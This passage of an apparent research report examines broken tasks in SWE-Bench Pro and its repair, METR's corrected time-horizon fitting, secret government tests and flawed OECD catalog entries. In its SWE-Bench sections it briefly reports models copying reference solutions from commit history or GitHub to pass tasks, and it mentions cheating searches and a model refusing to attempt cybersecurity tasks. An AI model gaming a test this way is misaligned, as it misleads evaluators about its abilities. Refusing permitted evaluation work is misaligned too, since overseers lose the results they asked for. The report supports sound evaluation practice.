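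Another user audited the whole public set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The user raised the problem in the benchmark's code repository but got no reply.

OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro stood for four and a half months after the first warning. Developers were also shifting from Verified to Pro, so the Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track Pro scores on its public dashboard.

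The Coding Agent Index, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, seems to have been the first prominent ranking to drop Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm removed Pro in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the right solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. After the firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had ranked lower before largely because it scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests.

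*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Scale AI, describes a leading model that copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Copying could therefore add 114 tasks, or almost 16 percentage points, to a score on the 731-task benchmark.

### OpenAI's audit of Pro

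OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the review of Pro's tests that was missing in February. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then had two groups examine those 286.

One review relied on AI agents with access to each task's code. The agents could run the tests, look at how models had failed, and check whether the surrounding code clarified a vague instruction, as it often would for a human programmer. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task. They formed their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements.

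The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most of the disagreement seems to be about lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4%) and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). That difference of 39 tasks is most of the overall gap of 49. The comparison is rough because the engineers often gave a task several labels.

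OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and considers the agents' count conservative. Both counts could be too low, because neither group looked at the 445 tasks the filter had passed. The filter also relied partly on failed attempts, so it could easily miss tests that were too lenient.

Pro's scores were also a problem, because the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can't score 80.3% without passing some of them. A model with that score fails 144 tasks. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, it would still have passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agents' review identified, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified.

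Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. The agents found only about 30 tasks where leniency was the main fault, which leaves at least 26 passes, or at least 36 using the engineers' figures, on tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. In those cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix or copied it. The pass rate doesn't show which of these happened, so some unknown part of the 57-point rise has little to do with better programming.

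OpenAI wrote, "We retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." It didn't name a replacement this time, and called for experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing AI models.

OpenAI published less detail than it had in 2024, when it released notes on every problem. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excluded Pro tasks only where there was published evidence that the individual task was broken. It excluded 112 tasks based on another public audit and only one more based on OpenAI's. Without a full list of the broken tasks, users couldn't easily remove them and keep using the rest of Pro.

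### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI released a repaired version, SWE-bench Pro V2, on September 22, 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI's retraction, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, a company that sells coding tools. Of the 731 tasks, Dan and colleagues repaired 391, discarded 89 and left 251 unchanged except for improvements to the shared scoring software.

The team corrected the instructions and left the tests alone. The instructions had to mention any behaviour that a hidden test checked, but not how to program it. Changing a test to fit the instructions would change what the benchmark measures, so when the fault lay in the tests, the team usually discarded the task. Whenever engineers corrected an instruction in response to an audit, another engineer who had never seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team released the correction only if that solution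 passed the hidden tests.

This check is good because it directly tests whether the instructions contain enough information. It also seems practical. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged, or about two hours per flagged task, although that figure may not cover an earlier round of repairs.

The engineers were needed because AI auditors raise a fair number of false alarms. The audits flagged 200 tasks (coincidentally the same number as in OpenAI's review), and the engineers rejected the complaint on 45 of them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall for an AI-assisted audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a computer's command line. The audit flagged about 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed another eight that did. These figures probably overstate the audit's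 accuracy, because the audit had helped decide which tasks were repaired.

Scale AI's count of repaired or discarded tasks (480, or 66% of the benchmark) is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, mostly because the two counted different things. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main change was to the scoring software or the test environment, for example to fix a script that ran a project's entire test collection when only a few tests counted. Another 21 had miscellaneous edits, and in 22 the instructions gave away part of the solution. The remaining 190 had the kinds of fault that OpenAI looked for.

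| Benchmark and audit | Tasks reviewed | Faulty tasks | Share of benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified, OpenAI's engineers | 138 of 500 | 82 | 16.4% |
| Pro, OpenAI's agents | 286 of 731 | 200 | 27.4% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 34.1% |
| Pro, Scale AI, all repairs and removals | all 731 | 480 | 65.7% |
| Pro, Scale AI, same kinds of fault as OpenAI | all 731 | 190 | 26.0% |

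So the benchmark's owner and its most prominent critic roughly agree on how common these faults are, though they may not have picked the same tasks.

The repair largely worked, but it came late. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, and each task was solved by at least one of the tested systems, so all the tasks are now solvable. The tests may still accept some wrong solutions, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have memorised the original fixes. By San Joaquin and colleagues' first criterion, saturation, V2 was already due for retirement as a test of the strongest models when it was released.

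Dan and colleagues argue that V2 is still useful for testing cheaper and smaller models, comparing costs, and checking that a new version of a product hasn't got worse. Scores on their additional set of 51 harder tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but that set doesn't separate the top four systems either. These uses and limits make the two companies' decisions easier to reconcile. OpenAI needs a benchmark that can measure its next model, which V2 can't do, but someone choosing between two inexpensive models can use V2 with fairly good confidence in the grading.

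### Scores from before and after a repair

Scores from before and after a repair can't be compared directly. Morph's list of developer-reported results has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6% on the original Pro, while Dan and colleagues measured 95.5% for it on V2. Plotted together, these scores would show a 31-point jump for a model that didn't change. The scaffold and settings may also have differed between the two runs, so the jump can't be attributed to the repair alone.

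If the maintainers only drop tasks, anyone with the task-by-task results can recalculate the old scores, but the overall score alone is not enough. For example, a model with 80.9% on Verified passed about 404 of the 500 problems. Dropping the 82 faulty problems leaves 418. The model's new score would be 77% (322 of 418) if it had passed all the faulty problems, and 97% (404 of 418) if it had passed none.

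When maintainers rewrite a task's instructions, the models have to be run again, because their old answers were responses to a different question. In one Pro task, the program has to list the applications on a computer. The hidden test expects "Sample", but the old instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". None of the models that Dan and colleagues ran on the old version solved the task. All five systems solved it once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending.

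The best evidence on what a repair does to a ranking comes from Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and ran 19 agents on both the old version, 2.0, and the new one, 2.1. The ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. But individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and some agents moved by up to three places. The line that best fits the results is

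$$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old score}.$$

This formula could convert old scores without rerunning the benchmark, accurately enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one but not to rank two neighbours on a leaderboard. An agent with 60% on the old version would get about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold scored more than 7 points above the formula's prediction, and the two weakest agents lost points where the formula predicts a gain. The errors are uneven because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard. Strong agents had already been producing valid solutions that the old tests rejected, whereas weak agents rarely solved those tasks in either version.

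Leaving a benchmark alone doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Twelve of the 28 tasks had broken since release because outside software or websites had changed. An agent tested in the first week faced a slightly different benchmark from one tested six months later, though both had the same version number. The time limit also affects scores. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues gave the model much more time.

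Most of the advice on this problem is about labelling versions. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version number next to the benchmark's name wherever the name appears. Reuel and colleagues recommend new version labels on individual tasks for small fixes, and a new release of the benchmark for large ones. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that the sites hosting the data could enforce versioning by assigning a new number whenever a file changes.

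Practice lags behind. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, lists the exact version of each one it used, but it identifies Verified and Pro only by a date and a code for the state of the files, with no version number. Researchers have also made their own selections from Pro. *One to More, More to One* uses 618 of the 731 tasks, and a quality check for *SWEPatchTest* (2026) kept 461. Dan and colleagues mention another repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, made by a different group. A "Pro score" from late 2026 could therefore refer to any of several sets of tasks.

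Publishing old and new scores side by side for a few models, as Buchanan and colleagues did for 19 agents, would solve much of this. The main results for Pro V2 don't include the same systems' scores on the original version.

### Use after retirement

Developers kept reporting Verified scores after OpenAI advised against it in February, when the record was 80.9%. By mid-September, the highest developer-reported score on Morph's list was 95.0%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model with that score fails 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty.

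Pro also remained in use after OpenAI's retraction on July 8, 2026, the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day V2 came out. Morph's list has developer-reported Pro scores for both models, and Opus 5.5's 89.9% is the highest on the list. If that score is for the original 731 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that the agents had called broken in their review.

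Several other leading models have no score on either benchmark in Morph's lists, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Their developers may have followed OpenAI's advice, or may have found a saturated test no longer useful. Morph takes these scores from another website, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that the developer didn't report one.

When Morph checked on October 24, a month after the release of V2, Scale AI's own public leaderboard still ranked models by their scores on the original 731 tasks.

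## How do safety institutes and independent evaluators correct their own results?

The faults in SWE-bench were in its tasks, but an evaluator with sound tasks can still publish a wrong number by making a mistake when turning thousands of passes and failures into a result. METR made this kind of mistake with its "time horizon", one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, and corrected it publicly in March 2026. Government institutes keep more of their tests secret, so outsiders have more trouble finding similar mistakes.

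### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

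METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each takes a person between about a second and 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no valid times, it uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

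$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, and $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success. The values of $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each model. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the bracket is zero and $p$ is 0.5. The slope, $\beta$, determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

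Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the slope. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours, and a slope of 0.8 gives about 2.1 hours. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a little over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

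### The penalty term

METR should have chosen the $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed results most likely. Until March 3, 2026, its code instead maximised

$$C \cdot L(h,\beta) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10,$$

where $L$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits. The formula comes from Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Statisticians often add a penalty like $\beta^2$, a technique called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise. But this one pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a task's length has no effect on whether the model succeeds. There was no good reason to favour that.

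The penalty flattened the curves. At the maximum, $C\,\partial L/\partial\beta = 2\beta$, which is positive, so a steeper curve would have fitted the data better.

The penalty's effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. In an invented example, a strong model's results fix the curve at 70% success on four-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon is 9.3 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.3 hours. If the penalty lowers the slope to 0.8, the 50% horizon rises to 11.5 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 2.0 hours. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the data fix the curve at a point below 50%, and flattening the curve shortens the 50% horizon.

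The real results followed this pattern. With the penalty effectively removed, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, so a corrected horizon of 12 hours could have been up to 15 hours before. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, and 80% horizons generally went up. METR left the penalty in the code but raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes it too weak to matter.

The regularization penalty had probably been there for about a year. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the growth trend was not sensitive to regularization, one of the settings they varied. However, one of their regularization checks used values from 0.01 to 0.2. If these are values of $1/C$, as seems likely, the range included METR's setting of 0.1 but not zero, so the check did not compare penalised curves with an unpenalised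 one.

The setting also mattered less then. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, far below the longest tasks, so there were plenty of results for both shorter and longer tasks. By early 2026 the best models had horizons close to the length of the longest tasks. Few longer tasks were left to constrain the curve, so the choice of method had more influence. METR's conclusion that regularization didn't matter may have been right at the time and become outdated later.

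### How METR disclosed the mistake

METR's time-horizon page has a dated list of updates. In the March 3, 2026 entry, METR wrote a single sentence saying it had "corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving the size or direction of the change. Barry's note gave both later that month, with a chart of every model's horizon before and after the fix.

METR doesn't say in either place who found the mistake. Outsiders had published several critiques of the time-horizon data in the preceding months, but it's unclear whether any of these critics noticed the penalty.

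METR did not change the version label. It calls its current task suite "Time Horizon 1.1" and was already using that suite when it added Opus 4.6 on February 20. Someone who copied a model's figure that day may therefore have a different number from someone who copied it in April, under the same label. Changing the label to "1.1.1" would have prevented this.

At least one later account reversed the direction of the correction. The software vendor MindStudio, citing an interview with one of the paper's authors, wrote that the penalty had lowered the 50% horizons and that fitting one slope for all models would raise them by around 35%. In Barry's results, the penalty had raised strong models' horizons, and a single slope lowers Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to a little over 8. A one-sentence notice that omits the direction of the change makes this confusion more likely, although Barry's note was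 publicly available.

METR's analysis code and raw data are also public, so Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, could refit the curves for 26 models. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's curve assumes that these two tenfold increases are equal improvements.

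Nguyen and Fithian's best statistical models beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy. The gain comes mostly from mid-range AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest AI models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their work refines METR's figures, and an outside check like this could have caught the penalty.

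### Did anyone revise their forecasts?

It's unclear whether anyone revised a forecast because of the fix. On January 14, a METR researcher made predictions for 2026, and the following month called the ones about software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That reassessment apparently came before the fix, when METR was still overstating some horizons by up to 25%.

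The difference would be small for most forecasts. Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that horizons double every 207 days. A 20% cut in a horizon is about a third of a doubling, so it would move a forecast by about 67 days, or by 46 days if horizons double every 143 days, as they found for 2024 models. Their central forecast for a model with a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

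The growth rate barely changes either. Even if the fix cut Opus 4.6's horizon by the full 20%, from 15 hours to 12, the number of doublings since GPT-4's 4 minutes would fall only from 7.8 to 7.5. Growth over that period would then be about 4% slower than it had seemed.

The correction matters more for claims about a single model, such as whether it has passed a fixed limit or overtaken a rival. Such claims were already weak before the correction. In January 2026, Kwa wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that he had no idea whether Claude's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

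### Choices that METR left alone

After finding one mistake, METR looked for others. Barry tested a range of alternatives and found several that would change recent models' 50% horizons by more than the penalty had:

| Change or source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Removing the penalty (the March fix) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
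| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Allowing for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Having a different selection of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

The current method gave an odd result in one of Barry's tests. He changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task, so a few real failures on such tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

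Using the same slope for every model would reduce this problem. It also predicted held-out results best among the methods Barry compared, but METR seems to have kept separate slopes for its published figures.

This is defensible because the penalty was a clear mistake, while separate slopes are one reasonable choice among several. Changing the method after every new analysis would also make an evaluator's results hard to compare over time. But "corrected" can make results sound more accurate than they are. METR fixed an error of up to 20% and kept a choice that makes a difference of about 30% for Opus 4.6.

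When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This partially deprecates the task suite, which is still usable for weaker models.

### A graph with no margin of error

METR had made a smaller correction in August 2025. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' own tests in 38% of the attempts. But METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was good enough for the projects to accept without further work.

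METR's original bar chart showed a confidence interval of [0, 0] for 15 failures in 15 attempts, which implies no uncertainty. But a model that produces acceptable code 18% of the time would still fail 15 times in a row in about 5% of cases. METR doesn't explain how it got this interval. One likely cause is bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. If all 15 results are failures, every new sample contains only failures, and the interval has no width. CORE-Bench's prediction intervals collapsed in a similar way.

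The day after the post's date, METR replaced the chart with a flow diagram and recorded the change in a changelog at the bottom of the page. In the entry, METR mentioned the wrong interval and linked to the tweet with the old chart, so readers of the page can compare the old chart with the new diagram. Someone who saw only the tweet would have to find the page to learn about the error, unless METR also posted a correction on Twitter.

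### Government institutes

CAISI came close to this kind of correction when it searched its old logs for cheating and had people confirm the cases. It's unclear whether CAISI then restated any score it had already published. It's also unclear whether CAISI, UK AISI or their counterparts elsewhere have written policies for correcting published evaluations.

The institutes are more explicit about errors in their draft guidance. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft called NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked readers to report, among other things, any content that was "incorrect, unclear, or otherwise problematic", and gave them until March 31. In November it did the same for a second draft, with comments open until February 22, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven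 Uplift* (2026) announced. (Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, compared with, say, an internet search. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.)

Asking for comments takes little effort and can find errors before anyone relies on a document. However, CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2. Commenters can post their own submissions, but outsiders can't see the full list of reported errors, so they can't check whether the final version addresses them. If two experts independently find the same mistake, they may not learn that they agree.

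### What official guidance asks of evaluators

NIST describes AI 800-2 as having three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Going by that outline, correcting published results isn't one of its main subjects.

The most detailed international guidance, *Best Practice* (July 2026), builds on this draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, and its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance covers automated tests of language models and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It still cites AI 800-2 as an initial public draft.

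Much of its advice would make a later correction easier:

- Give each version of an evaluation a semantic version number, so that people can trace a result to the exact version that produced it.
- Keep the full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers.
- Record the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and all the settings.
- When something goes wrong, document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what was done.
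- Compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences.

An evaluator that followed this advice could regrade old answers, identify which results a bug had affected, and rerun only those. With CORE-Bench, following just the last item of the advice might have revealed a problem if there had been a developer's score to compare with.

The International Network's advice on debugging covers problems that turn up while an evaluation is running. It doesn't say what to do if the evaluator finds a problem after publication, including whether to leave the old figure visible, how prominent a notice should be, or whom to tell. The Network also leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope, so it doesn't address when an error is large enough to change a conclusion.

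Its versioning rule also has a weakness, because the version number doesn't reflect how much a change affects scores. METR's fix cut some results by a fifth, but it would have counted as a bug fix and changed only the last number. A redesign that left every score about the same would look far more important. A sensible rule would be to change the first number whenever old and new scores are no longer comparable, as the Inspect Evals maintainers apparently did with CORE-Bench.

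### Secret tests

Outsiders could check most of the METR mistakes described here because METR publishes so much. Governments disclose far less about some of their tests. On August 3, 2026, the White House said that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document or the metrics. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests concern models' hacking abilities. Without the metrics, outsiders can't tell what a pass would mean or whether the government has calculated the result correctly.

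Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack may itself be useful to an attacker. Secrecy also prevents contamination. NIST's AITE programme, launched in July 2026, tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes this as more rigorous than conventional public benchmarks.

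METR's data offer some evidence on the contamination argument. About 15% of its tasks are public, and most models' 50% horizons change by only 5–10% when those are removed. Opus 4.6 is the exception, at 40%, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks that caused the difference. Publishing a small share of the tasks seems to have done little harm so far, though METR does ask developers not to train on them. This evidence doesn't help with tests that are dangerous to publish.

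Secrecy about the tasks doesn't require secrecy about everything else. What outsiders can correct depends on which material the evaluator releases:

| What the evaluator publishes | Errors outsiders could find |
| --- | --- |
| Overall scores only | Very few, mainly results that conflict with other tests |
| Pass or fail for every attempt at every task | Statistical mistakes, such as METR's penalty term |
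| Transcripts | Refusals, broken tools and cheating |
| Tasks and answer keys | Wrong answers and tests that are too strict or too lenient |

METR mostly operates at the second level. Nguyen and Fithian worked from a table that listed each attempt at a task, the model that made it, whether it succeeded and how long the task takes a person. They didn't need the tasks themselves, most of which are private. Safety institutes could probably publish similar tables for many of their tests, with numbers in place of task names. Some of these tables would still reveal too much, for example by showing which model is best at a particular kind of attack.

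A table like this wouldn't expose faulty grading. Before METR publishes a time horizon, it searches the runs for cheating, automatically and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. Outsiders can't check most of those decisions. The same table for UK AISI's cybersecurity tests would have shown that one model failed many tasks, but not that it had been refusing to try.

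To find errors of that kind, an institute with secret tasks needs reviewers who are allowed to see them. It could ask another country's institute to regrade a sample, or give outside experts access under a confidentiality agreement. Private companies are already involved in some of this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Outsiders found many of the faults in Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks. Far fewer people can check questions about dangerous chemistry, so those questions would get less outside review even if they were all public.

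The developer of the tested model could also review the results, since it can sometimes see them before publication and has the expertise to question them. But its main incentive is to find errors that make its model look bad. On an ordinary benchmark, it wants to find correct answers that the grader rejected, as happened with CORE-Bench. On a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score is undesirable, it has a reason to challenge successes that the model didn't deserve and little reason to report failures that should have counted as successes.

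## What do catalogs do about flawed entries?

Many people who run an evaluation found it in a catalog and haven't read the audits of it, so they may hear of a correction only if the catalog's publisher acts on it. Some publishers, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), only list tools that other people made. At least five entries that critics flagged in the OECD's large catalog in 2023 were still there two years later. Other publishers, such as the maintainers of Inspect Evals, hold the code themselves and can repair it.

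### The World Privacy Forum's review

In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of AI governance tools, meaning tools for mapping, measuring or managing the risks of AI systems. Kaye and Dixon examined more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international organisations, and judged that 18 fully met this definition. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised. VentureBeat quoted the phrase "faulty fixes" for these cases. Kaye and Dixon mostly call them "off-label" uses, after the practice of prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators haven't approved.

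| Publisher | How it used the criticised methods |
| --- | --- |
| ChileCompra (Chile's procurement agency) | Says in its standard bidding terms that LIME could serve as an explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Teaches Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, in a data science handbook |
| NITI Aayog (Indian government think tank) | Mentions SHAP and LIME in a policy paper |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Refers to the four-fifths rule and to two software packages that use it |
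| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Runs SHAP in its AI Verify testing software |
| US Government Accountability Office | Gives one of the same packages as an example of guidance |
| OECD | Lists 15 tools and metrics that use the methods |

The cases counted in the 38% differ a lot. AI Verify runs SHAP, whereas ChileCompra only names LIME as an option. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is also counted, although it had warned in an earlier document that explanation methods may themselves introduce bias. The figure therefore measures how far these methods had spread through official guidance, not how many tools gave wrong results. It's also rough, because Kaye and Dixon didn't draw the 18 tools at random. Even if they had, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 61%.

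### Why the three methods can mislead

The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. It compares the shares of applicants that an employer selects from different groups:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group in question}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages the group. But under the guidelines, smaller differences can sometimes count as adverse impact, and larger ones sometimes don't. In 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start.

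Those caveats are lost when a programmer turns the rule into a pass mark. Suppose a bank approves 98% of loan applications from one group and 90% from another. The ratio is 0.92, which passes comfortably, but the bank turns down the second group five times as often. The ratio also ignores sample size. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, which clearly fails, although with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. And a company can pass for women and for Black applicants while treating Black women badly, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

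Users may not know they are applying the rule. Only one of the 18 tools seems to name it directly. Several others refer to software packages that build on it (Aequitas, BlackBoxAuditing and IBM's AI Fairness 360).

SHAP and LIME have a different purpose, which is to explain why a model made a particular prediction, such as a low credit score. SHAP treats the model's inputs as players in a team and divides the credit for the prediction among them, using a concept from game theory called the Shapley value. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in $S$. Input $i$ then gets

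$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

SHAP's attribution depends on what the modeller counts as a player. Suppose income adds 10 points to someone's credit score and age adds 6. If the modeller includes a second column with the same income in another currency, and either column is enough to add the 10 points, SHAP gives each income column 5. Age now looks like the most important factor, though the score hasn't changed. Users can also misread the values. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant.

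LIME makes many small random changes to an input, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the original. The simple model serves as the explanation. Because the changes are random, a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. The simple model can also be a poor approximation, particularly of a complex system such as a neural network. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate the result.

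The methods can still be useful. Even some critics Kaye and Dixon cite think that SHAP gives real insight into a model and its data. The problem is official guidance that presents these methods as explanations but leaves out when they fail.

### The OECD's catalog

Anyone can submit entries to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and most of its contents come from outside the OECD. Kaye and Dixon flagged 15 entries: the three fairness packages and 12 that they link to SHAP, LIME or other uses of Shapley values.

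A few of those 12 look like weak cases. According to the OECD, Data Shapley estimates how much each training example is worth to a model. It doesn't explain individual predictions, so the criticisms of SHAP don't obviously apply to it. The web address that Kaye and Dixon give for one of the two LIME entries contains the words "artificial life simulator", so that entry may be an unrelated program with the same name.

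Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, responded to the concerns in Andrews's news report, *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. She said the OECD was aware of them and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend the ones it listed. She added that it was working on a way for people to notify it of problems. Dixon, who helped create the catalog, told VentureBeat that governance tools in general could improve meaningfully within six months.

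Two years later, SHAP, LIME, AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and Data Shapley were all still in the catalog, and the first four entries contained no warning. In the LIME entry, the OECD states that the method can "accurately capture the decision-making process" of a model in a specific case, and commends it for healthcare, finance and legal decisions. Some researchers cited in Kaye and Dixon's review recommend that such high-stakes decisions use models that people can interpret directly, without a separate explanation method.

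The OECD changed its SHAP entry, but not in response to the criticism. An older version had two sentences on what the method does. The newer one adds that SHAP is "theoretically sound" and lists 18,717 citations, and 11,500 stars and 1,800 forks on GitHub, as measures of its popularity. The LIME entry has the same three numbers. The two methods come from different papers and software projects, so at least one set of numbers is almost certainly wrong.

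Removing all the flagged entries would be an overreaction. The OECD's entry for *IBM AI Fairness 360* lists more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. Kaye and Dixon's objection concerns one of those algorithms, the Disparate Impact Remover. Adding a sentence about where the four-fifths rule applies would address the objection and keep the rest of the package available. Kaye and Dixon similarly recommend that every tool come with instructions on the contexts in which people should and shouldn't use it.

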